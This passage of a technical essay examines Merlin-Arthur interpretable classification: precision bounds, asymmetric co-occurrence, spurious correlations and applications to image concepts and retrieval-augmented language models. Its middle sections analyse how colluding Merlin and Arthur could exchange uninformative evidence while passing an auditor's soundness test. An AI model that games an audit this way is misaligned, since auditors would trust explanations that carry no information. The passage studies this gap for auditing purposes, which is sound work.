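The proof starts with the best Arthur and a Morgana who plays perfectly against him. Removing every data point on which Merlin fails or Morgana succeeds leaves D′. For any data point y in D′, Arthur accepts the feature Merlin shows as evidence for y's class, because otherwise y would have been removed. If some x in D′ contained the same feature but belonged to the other class, Morgana could show the feature from x, Arthur would name the wrong class, and x would have been removed. Therefore, all data points in D′ with that feature share a class.

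In the fish and fruit dataset, Merlin fails and Morgana succeeds on the same two crowded pictures, so ε_M = 2/14 = 1/7, and D′ consists of the twelve pictures with a single feature. Each fish occurs only once in D′, so its precision there is 1.

The average precision on the *whole* dataset is not always at least 1 − ε_M. In this example, it is 1/2, while 1 − ε_M is 6/7. *Interactive Classification 3*, a blog post that explains the theory, adds that fitting more features into the crowded pictures can make ε_M arbitrarily small, so no fixed correction would make the inequality hold.

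The theorem fails to carry over because a few data points can affect the precision of many features. Removing the crowded fish picture takes away 1/14 of the data but raises the precision of six features from 1/2 to 1. The user can't benefit from this, because they would have to look at the rest of the picture to tell whether a fish came from a picture in D′, and the evidence was supposed to make that unnecessary.

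A perfect Morgana is also a strong requirement, because she has to try every possible feature, which is feasible only for small inputs. The census records have 14 columns, so there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven of them. Exhaustive search is infeasible for photographs.

### The precision bound

The main result of Wäldchen and colleagues covers the whole dataset and allows all three players to make mistakes. It states that Merlin's average precision is at least

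1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB)).

B is the class imbalance, the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. It is 1 when the classes are equal in size and 9 when nine in ten data points belong to one class. α is Morgana's *relative success rate*, which measures how well she finds the kind of feature that Merlin uses.

To define α, let F_l be the features that Merlin shows in class l and that Arthur accepts as evidence for l. Let F_l* be all the data points, in either class, that contain such a feature. Then

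α = min over l, of P(Morgana makes Arthur answer l | x is in class −l and in F_l*) / P(Merlin makes Arthur answer l | x is in class l and in F_l*).

The comparison covers only data points in which a suitable feature exists. On these, Morgana only has to do about as well as Merlin. She does not have to succeed every time or find features that he could not. In the fish and fruit dataset, both selectors find a suitable feature wherever one exists, so α = 1/1 = 1.

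### The proof in three steps

The proof first uses Arthur's scores to draw a conclusion about Merlin's features as a set, then uses κ to get from that to a conclusion about individual features. It is easiest to follow with classes of equal size.

1. *Choose the set.* For each class l, take F_l, the features with which Merlin convinces Arthur. The definition of κ is a maximum over all feature sets, so it covers this one. For class −1 in the example, F_l is the six fish.

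2. *Measure how much of each class the set covers.* Merlin succeeds on at least 1 − ε_c of class l, so at least that share contains a feature from F_l. In the other class, every data point that contains such a feature gives Morgana an opening. If she never misses one, the set covers at most ε_s of that class. If she misses some, α corrects for it: the coverage of the wrong class divided by the coverage of the right class is at most ε_s/(α(1 − ε_c)). In the example this is (1/7)/(6/7) = 1/6, the ratio for the fish as a set.

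3. *Pass from the set to its members.* By the definition of κ, the same ratio for individual features is on average at most κ times as large. If the ratio for a feature is r, the share of its data points in the wrong class is r/(1 + r). This function is concave, meaning that it flattens as r grows, so the average share is no larger than the share at the average ratio. Putting in the largest possible value of r gives (κε_s/α)/(1 − ε_c + κε_s/α). In the example r = 6 × 1/6 = 1 and the share is 1/2, which is exactly right for a single fish.

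Merlin fails to convince Arthur on the remaining data points, which make up at most a share ε_c of each class. The proof assumes the worst case, in which their features have a precision of 0, and this adds ε_c to the total error. Subtracting both errors from 1 gives the bound. If the classes differ in size, the bound also depends on B, because each class is weighted by its size.

### How fast the guarantee disappears

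With α = B = 1, ε_c = ε_s = 1/7 and κ = 6, the bound for the 14 pictures is

1 − 1/7 − (6/7)/(6/7 + 6/7) = 1 − 1/7 − 1/2 = 5/14 ≈ 0.36.

The true average precision is 0.5, so the bound is correct but loose by 1/7. The gap comes from the worst-case assumption about Merlin's failures. The proof subtracts the two crowded pictures in full, then subtracts the whole 1/2 as though they had not been removed.

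Leaving out κ, which amounts to setting it to 1, gives

1 − 1/7 − (1/7)/(6/7 + 1/7) = 5/7 ≈ 0.71.

This is above the true value, so the supposed guarantee is false.

Setting κ to 1 causes a larger error with 99 fish and 99 fruit. Completeness and soundness are then 99%, and κ is 99. The correct lower bound on precision is 0.49, just below the true value of 0.5. For n fish and n fruit the bound is 1/2 − 1/(n + 1), which approaches the true value as n grows, and no better bound of this form is possible for such data. With κ set to 1, the formula gives 0.98. Converted to mutual information, this would guarantee about 0.86 bits out of a possible 1, even though the evidence carries no information.

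The following values assume α = B = 1. "Bits" is the average information about the class that the bound guarantees Merlin's evidence carries.

| κ | Bound at 90% completeness and soundness | Bits | Bound at 99% completeness and soundness | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
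| 95 | below 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

At 90%, the guarantee disappears once κ reaches 6 and the bound falls to 0.5. At 99%, it disappears when κ reaches about 95. Higher scores therefore give more protection, but how much depends on κ, a property of the data that the scores do not measure. The first row is also used in practice. *Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025), which trains language models to answer from retrieved documents, drops κ from the formula and interprets 90% on both scores as a guarantee of 0.28 bits. If κ were 2, that figure would be halved.

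Measurement error lowers these values further, since a test set gives only estimates of ε_c and ε_s. Wäldchen and colleagues add a margin of √(ln(4/η)/(2N)) to each error rate, where N is the number of test examples and η is the accepted probability of being wrong. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. With 1,000 examples per class and η = 0.05, the margin is 0.047. A measured 99% then counts as about 94.3%, and the bound at κ = 6 falls from 0.93 to 0.68.

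### More than two classes

The theorem covers only two classes. Turan and colleagues extend it by comparing each class in turn with all the others combined. With 1,000 equally common classes, B = 999 in every comparison. They warn that a large B makes the bound more conservative.

The effect on the formula is slight when κε_s is small. At 99% completeness and soundness, with κ = α = 1, the bound is 0.98 for B = 1 and still rounds to 0.98 for B = 999. But when B = 999, someone who always answers "some other class" is right 99.9% of the time without any evidence, and the initial uncertainty about the answer is only 0.011 bits. A precision of 0.98 allows up to 0.14 bits of uncertainty, which is more than the initial amount, so the bound guarantees no information. Turan and colleagues treat the theory as a guide to design and do not calculate numerical guarantees for their experiments.

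### When Morgana is weaker than Merlin

The bound depends on κ and α only through the ratio κ/α, so lowering Morgana's α from 1 to 0.05 weakens the guarantee as much as multiplying κ by 20.

Such values of α are easy to reach. Wäldchen and colleagues describe a simple Morgana who tries features at random until one works or she runs out of attempts. If only one of an image's 1,000 features would fool Arthur and she gets 50 attempts, she finds it about 5% of the time. If Merlin always finds his feature, α is about 0.05. With measured completeness and soundness both at 99% and κ = 1, this lowers the bound from 0.98 to 0.82.

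The correction works only if α is known. Suppose the fish and fruit dataset contained many copies of each picture, and Morgana overlooked half of the crowded ones. She would fool Arthur half as often, so soundness would rise from 6/7 to 13/14, although Merlin's evidence would be as uninformative as before. Both ε_s and α would halve, so ε_s/α would stay at 1/7. Someone who assumed α = 1 would wrongly conclude from the higher soundness that the evidence had improved.

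Giving both selectors the same algorithm helps, but it does not always make them equally successful, because the rest of the input can make the same feature easy to find in one class and hard to find in the other. Wäldchen and colleagues construct an extreme case:

- Images in class −1 have only k pixels that are not zero, and the values of these pixels add up to a fixed number s.
- For each such image, class +1 has a partner that contains the same k pixels among many other non-zero ones.
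- Merlin shows all k non-zero pixels for class −1, and any k + 1 non-zero pixels for class +1.
- Arthur answers −1 if the values add up to s, +1 if he receives k + 1 pixels, and "don't know" otherwise.

Arthur is right every time. Yet the evidence for class −1 is uninformative, since the same k pixels occur in one image of each class. Merlin finds them immediately because they are the only non-zero pixels in the image. To fool Arthur, Morgana has to search an image with many non-zero pixels for some that add up to s. This is the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. She will usually fail, so soundness will look excellent. Wäldchen and colleagues expect the surrounding features to matter much less in most real data, but they have no proof.

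The choice of Morgana therefore matters a great deal in an audit. If a company used a Merlin-Arthur system for hiring, an auditor could check its soundness with a separate Morgana, but Wäldchen and colleagues stress that the check depends on whether the auditor's Morgana has as much computing power as the company's Merlin. They suggest giving Morgana more steps or more starting points when the selectors are search procedures. Turan and colleagues use neural networks of the same design for both selectors and take this as a sign that α is not tiny, but do not estimate it. They interpret their soundness scores as robustness against the kind of adversary they trained, so the scores do not measure how well Arthur would do against a stronger one.

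## How much asymmetric co-occurrence matters in real data

The fish and fruit pictures are invented, so they show that a large κ can ruin the guarantee but not how often this happens. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that κ and Morgana's relative success rate α are both bounded by some constant, though they admit that they cannot currently confirm that κ is small for a dataset. They are optimistic because a data point may hold too few features for κ to be large, a set of features with a large κ may be hard to find, and a strategy built on such a set may fail on new data.

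### Counting the features in a data point

Asymmetric co-occurrence requires many features to appear in the same data point. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ is therefore at most K, the largest number of features in any single data point.

The proof counts the same features in two ways. Take a feature set F and a class l. Assign to each class-l data point in F* one feature from F that it contains, and let w(z) be the share of these data points assigned to feature z. Each of them contains z, so w(z) is at most P(z | l), the share of class-l data points in F* that contain z. The average of the ratio κ_l(z, F) is then

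Σ w(z) · P(z | −l) / P(z | l) ≤ Σ P(z | −l).

The right-hand side is the average number of features from F in a wrong-class data point, which cannot exceed K. In the six-fish example, the only wrong-class picture contains all six fish, so the limit is 6, and κ reaches it.

How much this helps depends on what counts as a feature. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 pixels, so a 5 × 5 cutout can sit in 24 × 24 = 576 positions, and κ is at most 576. For cutouts of a fixed shape, this limit grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels in the image. Even with α = B = 1 and perfect completeness, at κ = 576 the precision bound exceeds 0.5 only if soundness is above 99.8%. If Merlin may choose only among 16 non-overlapping 7 × 7 squares, κ is at most 16, and soundness above 93.75% is enough.

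When Merlin may show any subset of the pixels, K is 2^784, or about 10^236, which is too large a limit to be useful. Wäldchen and colleagues give an example in which κ does grow exponentially. One class contains every image with exactly m red pixels, and the other contains an all-red image. Merlin's evidence is a set of m red pixels. Each image in the first class contains one such set, and the all-red image contains all of them, so κ is the number of ways to choose m pixels out of d. This is 6 for 4 pixels and m = 2, as in the fish example, and 184,756 for 20 pixels and m = 10.

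κ is also at most the number of data points in the larger class, so a finite collection cannot reach the largest of these values. But a class of 6,000 images still allows a κ of up to 6,000.

### The search for a deceptive set

Even if a dataset contains a set of features with a large κ, Merlin and Arthur have to find it. Wäldchen asks how hard this is when the two collude to make their evidence as uninformative as possible while their scores still satisfy an auditor.

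The problem can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are data points in the class, data points outside it, and certificates (possible pieces of evidence). A line joins each certificate to every data point that contains it. A certificate's precision is the share of its lines that go to data points in the class. The colluders assign each data point in the class a certificate to minimize average precision, subject to minimum levels of completeness and soundness.

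Wäldchen shows that anyone who could always solve this problem could also solve *densest-k-subgraph*, the well-known hard problem of choosing k nodes in a network with as many links among them as possible. Suppose the network is five people, where A, B and C are all friends with each other, C is also friends with D, and D with E, which makes five friendships. This network translates into a dataset as follows.

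1. Each person becomes a data point outside the class.
2. Each friendship becomes two data points in the class and two certificates. The clean certificate occurs only in those two data points, so its precision is 1. The deceptive certificate also occurs in the data points of the two friends, so its precision is 2/4.
3. Completeness must be perfect, so Arthur has to accept every certificate that Merlin uses.
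4. Morgana may fool Arthur on at most k = 3 of the five people.

Each time Merlin uses a deceptive certificate, he exposes both friends to Morgana. If he exposes A, B and C, he can use deceptive certificates for three friendships, which lowers the average precision to 0.7. If he exposes C, D and E, he can use only two, and the average is 0.8. The most deceptive strategy therefore exposes the group with the most friendships. Finding that group is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm always finds the most deceptive strategy unless P = NP.

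Colluders might settle for a strategy that is nearly as deceptive. Here Wäldchen relies on the *Dense-vs-Random conjecture*, which is roughly that no efficient algorithm can tell a random network from one that hides an unusually dense part. If this is true, no efficient algorithm for densest-k-subgraph can guarantee a result within a factor of n^(1/4−ε) of the best, where n is the number of nodes and ε is any positive number. The number of certificates, m, can grow with the square of n, so the factor for deceptive certificates, which applies to 1 minus the average precision, becomes m^(1/8−ε). If the colluders instead fix how uninformative the evidence must be and maximise soundness, the factor is m^(1/4−ε), but this rests on a stronger conjecture about networks whose links can join more than two nodes.

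Wäldchen warns that these results do not yet rule out deception. The gap between the precision that the scores suggest and the worst possible precision can be of order m, far larger than m^(1/8). For example, 99 fish and 99 fruit give m = 198 certificates. The scores suggest that precision falls short of 1 by 0.01, but the true shortfall is 0.5, 50 times as large. The eighth root of 198 is about 1.9. If Merlin's shortfall were smaller than the worst case by that factor, his average precision would be 0.74, still far below the suggested 0.99.

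The theorem is also a worst-case result, showing that every efficient algorithm fails on some datasets, which may be rare. Wäldchen points out that classification is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet machine learning often succeeds at it. The fish and fruit dataset is an easy case because "any fish means −1" takes no search, and neither does "any m red pixels" in the exponential example. Wäldchen nevertheless expects Merlin's features to be "far from uninformative", which a worst-case theorem cannot establish. An average-case result would be stronger but would require knowing what the graphs of real datasets look like.

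### The conjecture in late 2026

*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two theorists, describes how OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis (ETH) in October. ETH held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, requires exponential time. The result also refuted SETH, the strong version of ETH. Another post on the blog, *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), notes that the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-standing assumption about computational hardness, now has a proof.

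The refutation of ETH does not settle Dense-vs-Random, a separate assumption that appears to still be open. Dense-vs-Random rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. The new algorithm takes less than exponential time but far more than polynomial time, with an exponent that grows like n log log n/√(log n) for n variables. The NP-hardness result also still holds, since it depends only on P ≠ NP.

The evidence that densest-k-subgraph is hard has nonetheless weakened, because theorists had also derived hardness results for it from ETH. *A Note on Approximability of Densest At-Least-k-Subgraph* (2026) cites such results, but its own proof that a related problem is hard assumes that variants of densest-k-subgraph are hard. If Dense-vs-Random also proved false, finding the most deceptive strategy would still be NP-hard, but Wäldchen's argument would no longer show that finding a nearly optimal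 one is hard.

### Strategies that have to work on new data

Merlin and Arthur learn their strategy from training data, while the auditor measures completeness and soundness on a test set. Wäldchen and colleagues argue that this separation excludes any feature set over-fitted to the training data, such as an intricate pattern of pixels, but they offer no experiment that isolates the effect.

The argument is convincing for memorised patterns but weak for natural categories. An Arthur that has learned to answer −1 for any fish will also do so for fish it has never seen. The argument also concerns only how often training produces a deceptive strategy. If scores on the test set are high, whatever strategy Arthur learned has already generalised, so the argument cannot be a reason to trust those scores.

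### Measured precision on handwritten digits

To test their assumption on MNIST, Wäldchen and colleagues trained Merlin-Arthur classifiers to distinguish twos from fours and sixes from nines, using a limited number of pixels as evidence. Small pixel patterns recur across these images, so the researchers could estimate precision by counting. They then compared the measured average precision with the theoretical bound.

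The measured precision never fell below the bound. The bound was close to it for large masks but dropped sharply for very small ones. One reason is that Arthur, given few pixels, tends to fail on one of the two classes, which raises ε_c, the error rate of the worse class. Results also varied much more across ten training runs when the masks were small.

The bound was tightest when both selectors used the same method, either a neural network or a search procedure that optimises the mask for each image. When Merlin was a network and Morgana a search procedure, the bound was too pessimistic. Merlin could use only what it had learned from the training images, while Morgana could optimise directly on the test images.

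Wäldchen and colleagues take these results as evidence for their assumption about κ and α. The evidence is limited because κ is a maximum over all feature sets, and the experiment checks only the features that Merlin chose. A dataset could have a large κ that Merlin never exploited. The test is also weak for small masks, where the bound is so low that precision could hardly fall below it. It is weak for large masks too, because they recur in fewer images, and a pattern that occurs only in its own image automatically has a measured precision of 1.

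A second MNIST experiment, with the digits 1 to 5, is more informative. Wäldchen and colleagues estimated how much information Arthur gets from Merlin's *choice* of feature rather than from the feature itself. They took the uncertainty about the class that remains once one knows the feature is present, and subtracted the most uncertainty that Arthur's error rate P_e allows:

H(class | feature present) − [H_b(P_e) + P_e log₂(number of classes − 1)].

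If the result is positive, at least that much information comes from the choice. For the 14 fish and fruit pictures, the first term is 1 bit and the bracket is H_b(1/7) ≈ 0.59 bits, so at least 0.41 bits come from the choice. This measure would therefore reveal the problem that completeness and soundness don't detect.

Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur kept the error rate low on MNIST while exchanging uninformative features. With Morgana and ε_s below 0.05, the measure fell to zero even for small masks, and Arthur made more errors when he received few pixels. So the trained system showed no sign of exploiting asymmetric co-occurrence. However, zero is only a lower limit, and the calculation again requires features that recur.

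### Concepts instead of pixels

Turan and colleagues scaled the method up to photographs with Neural Concept Verifier (NCV). A pretrained model turns a picture into a list of concept scores. For photographs, this model is CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches text, and the concepts come from a vocabulary of 10,000 terms based on image captions. Merlin and Morgana each choose 32 concepts, and Arthur classifies the picture from the chosen concepts and their scores. For comparison, Turan and colleagues trained a Merlin-Arthur classifier that uses pixels as evidence.

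| Dataset | Evidence | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 32 concepts | 83.32% | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 pixels | 15.27% | 96.31% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 32 concepts | 67.04% | 99.94% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 pixels | 35.06% | 99.65% |

ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier, reached 81.45% on CIFAR-100 and 76.01% on ImageNet. NCV did slightly better on CIFAR-100 and clearly worse on ImageNet.

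The pixel system shows that soundness means little without completeness. On CIFAR-100, Morgana rarely made it give a wrong answer, but it also seldom gave a right one on Merlin's evidence. In a balanced two-class task, these scores would put the precision bound below zero even with κ = α = 1. The comparison does not show that pixels are worse evidence in general, because the pixel system could show only about 3% of a CIFAR-100 picture and 2% of an ImageNet picture, and started from a smaller network.

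With soundness as close to perfect as NCV's, the bound would stay high even with a lot of asymmetric co-occurrence. In a balanced two-class task with NCV's CIFAR-100 scores, κ/α would have to reach about 4,000 before the bound fell to 0.5. But nobody knows whether the actual ratio is below that, since, as Turan and colleagues note, there is no general way to estimate κ or α from data.

They suggest an upper limit: if each input has at most m_max active concepts, κ is at most m_max. But this counts single concepts, and Merlin's evidence is a set of them. There are about 10^92 ways to choose 32 concepts out of 10,000, so counting features gives no useful limit here. Nobody can repeat the MNIST comparison either, because CLIP's scores are continuous and the same combination of values almost never recurs.

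### Answers from retrieved documents

Deiseroth and colleagues apply the protocol to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers questions from documents that a search system has found. Arthur is the language model. Merlin and Morgana each hide 60% of the document, either whole sentences or single words. Merlin tries to make the correct answer as likely as possible, and Morgana tries to make Arthur give a wrong one. Arthur may also reply "Reject".

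Testing every combination of hidden sentences would take exponentially many runs. Each selector therefore hides one sentence at a time, records how Arthur's answer probabilities change, and then hides the highest-scoring sentences together. To fit the two-class theory, Deiseroth and colleagues treat the correct answer as one class and everything else as the other.

Training with Merlin and Morgana made models much harder to mislead. One test used a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 51% to 80% but left soundness at 26%. Merlin-Arthur training gave 83% accuracy, 90% soundness and 90% completeness. Deiseroth and colleagues measured soundness and completeness only on questions that the model answers correctly from the full document. The improvement in soundness, at least against this Morgana,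 doesn't depend on κ, but the conversion of the scores into guaranteed information does.

For this they define the *explained information fraction*,

EIF = (1 − H_b(p)) / (1 − H_b(C)),

where p is the lower bound on precision and C is the model's accuracy with the full document. The numerator is the information that the evidence is guaranteed to carry about whether an answer is correct, and the denominator is roughly the information in the model's own predictions. If completeness, soundness and accuracy are all 90%, the numerator is the 0.28 bits mentioned earlier, the denominator is 0.53 bits and the EIF is 0.52.

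Oddly, the fraction rises as the model's accuracy falls. With the same 0.28 bits and an accuracy of 80%, it would be 1. The published figures avoid this because they cover only questions the model answers correctly, which makes the denominator 1. For the HotpotQA model above, the published fraction is 0.31.

All these figures assume that κ is about 1. Deiseroth and colleagues attribute this assumption to Wäldchen and colleagues, who assume only that κ is bounded by some constant, which could be 6 or 95. Their appendix offers further reasons, none of which involves a measurement:

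- *They use thousands of random samples.* A larger sample gives better estimates of the error rates but leaves κ unchanged, because κ belongs to the distribution that the samples come from.
- *A large κ would occur only in malformed data, for example with many conflicting expressions, which preprocessing could filter out.* The fish and fruit pictures contain no contradictions. A plausible counterpart in text is a list or index page that repeats phrases from many other documents.
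- *Adversarial training suppresses the remaining correlations.* With the fish and fruit, it does not, because Arthur would lose six correct answers for each error he avoided.

Counting features doesn't do much to rule out a large κ either. If a document has ten sentences and a selector hides six, there are 210 possible pieces of evidence, so κ could be as high as 210. If the selector hides 60 out of 100 words, there are about 10^28 possible pieces of evidence.

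The result depends heavily on the value assumed for κ. With the HotpotQA model's two scores both rounded to 90%, the formula gives a fraction of about 0.28 if κ is 1, 0.14 if κ is 2 and zero if κ is 6.

### A small κ does not protect a debate

Even a proof that κ is small would help only when Arthur judges evidence from one selector at a time. In the number-pair dataset described earlier, Arthur receives evidence from both selectors, as in a debate, and is always right even though the numbers are uninformative.

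Each pair contains only two numbers, so if each piece of evidence is a single number, κ cannot exceed 2. Wäldchen and colleagues give an example that reaches this limit, using four features: a 2 in second place, a 3 in first place, a 6 in second place and a 7 in first place. In class −1, each feature appears in a different pair, [1, 2], [3, 4], [5, 6] and [7, 8], while in class +1 all four appear in just two pairs, [3, 2] and [7, 6].

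If Arthur has to judge each number alone, both error rates are at least 1/3, and at 1/3 the precision bound is

1 − 1/3 − (2/3)/(2/3 + 2/3) = 1/6.

This is well below the true average precision of about 1/2, so the bound holds. In the debate, both error rates are zero, so the same formula would give a precision of 1 for any value of κ, but the true precision is still about 1/2. Wäldchen and colleagues conclude that a similar guarantee for debate would need stronger restrictions on the data or on the strategies Arthur may use.

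## Spurious correlations, with cases from image recognition

A spurious correlation lets a system score highly with evidence that predicts the label within the dataset but has no bearing on the label itself. Premise 2 therefore holds, but premise 3 fails. With codes and asymmetric co-occurrence, the evidence behind a high score can be uninformative even within the dataset.

### Changing the feature and holding the rest fixed

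People often describe a spurious correlation loosely, as a pattern that works on the training data and is unreliable elsewhere. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, makes the idea more exact with restaurant reviews such as "The pizza was delicious", which consist of a subject, a linking verb and an adjective. With numbers filled in, the example might contain 200 reviews:

| Subject | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
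|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 90 | 10 |
| Sushi | 10 | 90 |

"Pizza" has a precision of 0.9 as evidence for a positive review, so it is informative. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "The pizza was delicious" leaves the review positive. The label is *counterfactually invariant* to a feature if changing that feature, with everything else held fixed, never changes the label. A feature is spuriously correlated with the label if it is informative in the dataset and the label is invariant to it.

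A feature can also be uninformative even when the label depends on it. In the film reviews described earlier, "not" does not predict the label by itself, but adding or removing it reverses the verdict.

Anyone can calculate a precision from the data, but invariance concerns reviews that nobody wrote, so it requires knowledge of the subject. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness has no meaningful definition without such knowledge. Researchers also use the word "spurious" in different ways. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that many features researchers call spurious in language tasks do affect the label, so a model should not ignore them.

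*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) traces spurious correlations to a third factor that is informative about both the feature and the label, such as the reviewers' taste in food. It distinguishes two tests for a model. An *invariance test* changes something that should not matter and checks whether the prediction stays the same. A *sensitivity test* makes the smallest change that should flip the label and checks whether the prediction flips.

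### Water in photographs of boats

Suppose a dataset has 500 pictures of boats and 500 of other things. Water appears in 475 of the boat pictures and in 25 of the others, and every picture without water has dry land instead. Merlin and Morgana can show only water or land. Arthur answers "boat" to water and "other" to land.

- *Completeness is 95%.* Merlin can show water in 475 of the 500 boat pictures and land in 475 of the 500 others.
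- *Soundness is 95%.* Morgana can show water in 25 of the other pictures and land in 25 of the boat pictures.
- *The precision of water as evidence for "boat" is 95%.* Of the 500 pictures with water, 475 show boats. That is worth 0.71 bits out of a possible 1.

With 19 fish and 19 fruit, completeness and soundness would also be 95%, but every feature would have a precision of 50%. The difference is in κ, which is 19 for the fish and fruit and 1 for the boats. With κ = α = B = 1, the precision bound of Wäldchen and colleagues is

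1 − 0.05 − 0.05/(0.95 + 0.05) = 0.90,

and Merlin's true average precision is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. So the guarantee is correct and almost exact, and the evidence really is informative. But a boat in a dry dock is still a boat, and an empty lake does not contain one.

Morgana is little help here because she can only select parts of the existing picture. She can show water in a picture without a boat only if the test set includes such pictures. In the following table, the boat pictures and Arthur's rule stay the same, and the other 500 pictures vary.

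| Other pictures with water | Soundness on the other pictures | Precision of water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | 95% | 95% |
| 250 | 50% | 66% |
| 475 | 5% | 50% |

In the first row, nothing in the other pictures contradicts Arthur's rule, so it looks perfect. In the last row, water is equally common in both classes, like the sea in the boat and island pictures. Completeness on the other pictures falls along with soundness because Merlin has no land to show in a picture full of water, but both fall only if the test set includes pictures of water without boats.

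Training would push Merlin somewhat towards showing the boat itself. If Arthur could recognise every boat, completeness and soundness would rise from 95% to 100%. This gain of five percentage points shrinks as the correlation in the dataset gets stronger.

### Informative or misrepresented

Wäldchen and colleagues prove a result about datasets that misrepresent the world, and use water in boat photographs as their example. For a feature z, they define its bias as

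d_z = |P_dataset(class | z) − P_world(class | z)|.

If 95% of the water pictures in the dataset show boats, but only 50% of water pictures in the world do, the bias of water is 0.45.

1. The precision bound limits how far Merlin's average precision in the dataset can fall short of 1. Call this limit e. With both error rates at 0.01 and κ = α = B = 1, e is 0.02.
2. By Markov's inequality, the evidence has a precision of at least 1 − δ in the dataset for at least a share 1 − e/δ of the data points. With δ = 0.1, that is a precision of 0.9 for at least 80% of them.
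3. Precision in the world differs from precision in the dataset by at most d_z. For the same 80%, it is therefore at least 0.9 − d_z.

If one of these pieces of evidence turns out to have a precision of only 0.5 in the world, its bias must be at least 0.4. In the words of Wäldchen and colleagues, a feature that Merlin and Arthur exchange is either informative or "incorrectly represented in the dataset". (The printed lemma multiplies κε_s by α, but the theorem behind it divides by α, and only division fits the proof.)

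An auditor cannot use the result to determine which of the two is the case, because nobody can calculate d_z from the dataset alone. The result is still useful for diagnosis, since someone who finds it odd that Merlin shows water for "boat" knows where the dataset may be biased.

It also needs a small κ. Suppose the 14 fish and fruit pictures represented the world exactly. Every fish would have a precision of 0.5 in both the pictures and the world, with no bias, so it would be neither informative nor misrepresented. This doesn't contradict the lemma, because with κ = 6 the limit e is 9/14, and the lemma then guarantees almost nothing.

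The lemma also has a gap, because d_z compares frequencies. If 95% of the world's water pictures did show boats, the bias would be zero and water would count as informative, even though a boat out of water is still a boat. The lemma therefore covers correlations that hold only in the dataset, but not those that hold in the world for reasons unrelated to the label.

A companion result shows that each error rate can grow by at most the *total variation distance* between the test set and the world. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of pictures of one class. In the table above, the number of water pictures rises from 25 to 250 out of 500, a distance of 0.45. Morgana's success rate on the 500 pictures rises from 0.05 to 0.50, the full amount allowed.

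### Evidence that predicts equally well everywhere

One remedy is to look for evidence whose link to the label is stable. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, divide the training data into *environments*, groups in which features occur with different frequencies. The selector must then maximise the information that its evidence Z carries about the label Y, under a constraint that involves the environment E:

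maximise I(Y; Z) subject to Y ⊥ E | Z.

The constraint means that, for someone who already has the evidence, knowing the environment doesn't help to predict the label.

Chang and colleagues use the example of a beer review in which the task is to predict the score for smell. The passage about smell determines the score. The passage about taste correlates with the score because the two senses are related, and the overall verdict correlates with it because smell affects the verdict. The probabilities are chosen so that each passage alone predicts the score correctly 90% of the time. Rewarding a selector only for accuracy therefore does not favour the smell passage over the others. In a second environment, 60% of the smell passages are favourable instead of 50%, and nothing else changes.

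| Passage | Chance of a good score if the passage is favourable | Chance of a bad score if it is unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Smell | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Overall verdict | 0.926 | 0.867 |
| Taste | 0.912 | 0.883 |

All six values were 0.9 in the first environment. Only those for smell stay there, so only the smell passage satisfies the constraint.

To enforce the constraint in training, Chang and colleagues give two classifiers the same evidence and give one of them the environment as well. If that classifier predicts better than the other, the evidence is not invariant and the selector loses reward.

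This test could identify water as a spurious cue if the 1,000 pictures came from two collections in which water predicts boats differently. Suppose all 250 boat pictures and none of the 250 others in the first collection contain water, while 225 of the 250 boat pictures and 25 of the 250 others in the second do. A picture with water then shows a boat with probability 1 in the first collection and 0.9 in the second, so the classifier that is given the collection does better. If both collections had the same 95% pattern, the two classifiers would do equally well and water would pass the test.

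The method therefore assumes that someone has sorted the data into environments, and that the spurious link differs between them while the genuine link stays the same. A later application, *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021), states the second assumption explicitly. Chang and colleagues suggest the brand of beer as an environment, since some brands look better than they taste. They also prove that the smell passage is the safest choice for the worst possible new environment, provided that the causal diagram is right and training finds the optimum.

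In their diagram, valid evidence causes the label. For photographs, it is more natural to treat the boat as the cause of the pixels. The precision of imperfect evidence for a real boat, such as a blurred hull, would then change whenever boats became more common, as with the overall verdict in the beer review. The method could therefore reject the hull along with the water.

### Source tags on horse photographs

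The best-known cases of spurious correlations in images come from 2019 and 2020, before the current generation of vision models. Researchers named the problem after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans responded to his questioners' facial expressions and failed when he could not see their faces.

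Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network that had already trained on the much larger ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that summarises local patterns in the image. On horses they scored 81.60% and 80.45%, with no statistically significant difference. (The measure is "average precision", which here means how well a classifier ranks pictures of horses above other pictures.)

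A heatmap of the pixels that contributed most to the network's decision covered the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmap was concentrated in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag with copyright information. The benchmark had been widely used for years, and apparently nobody had noticed the tags.

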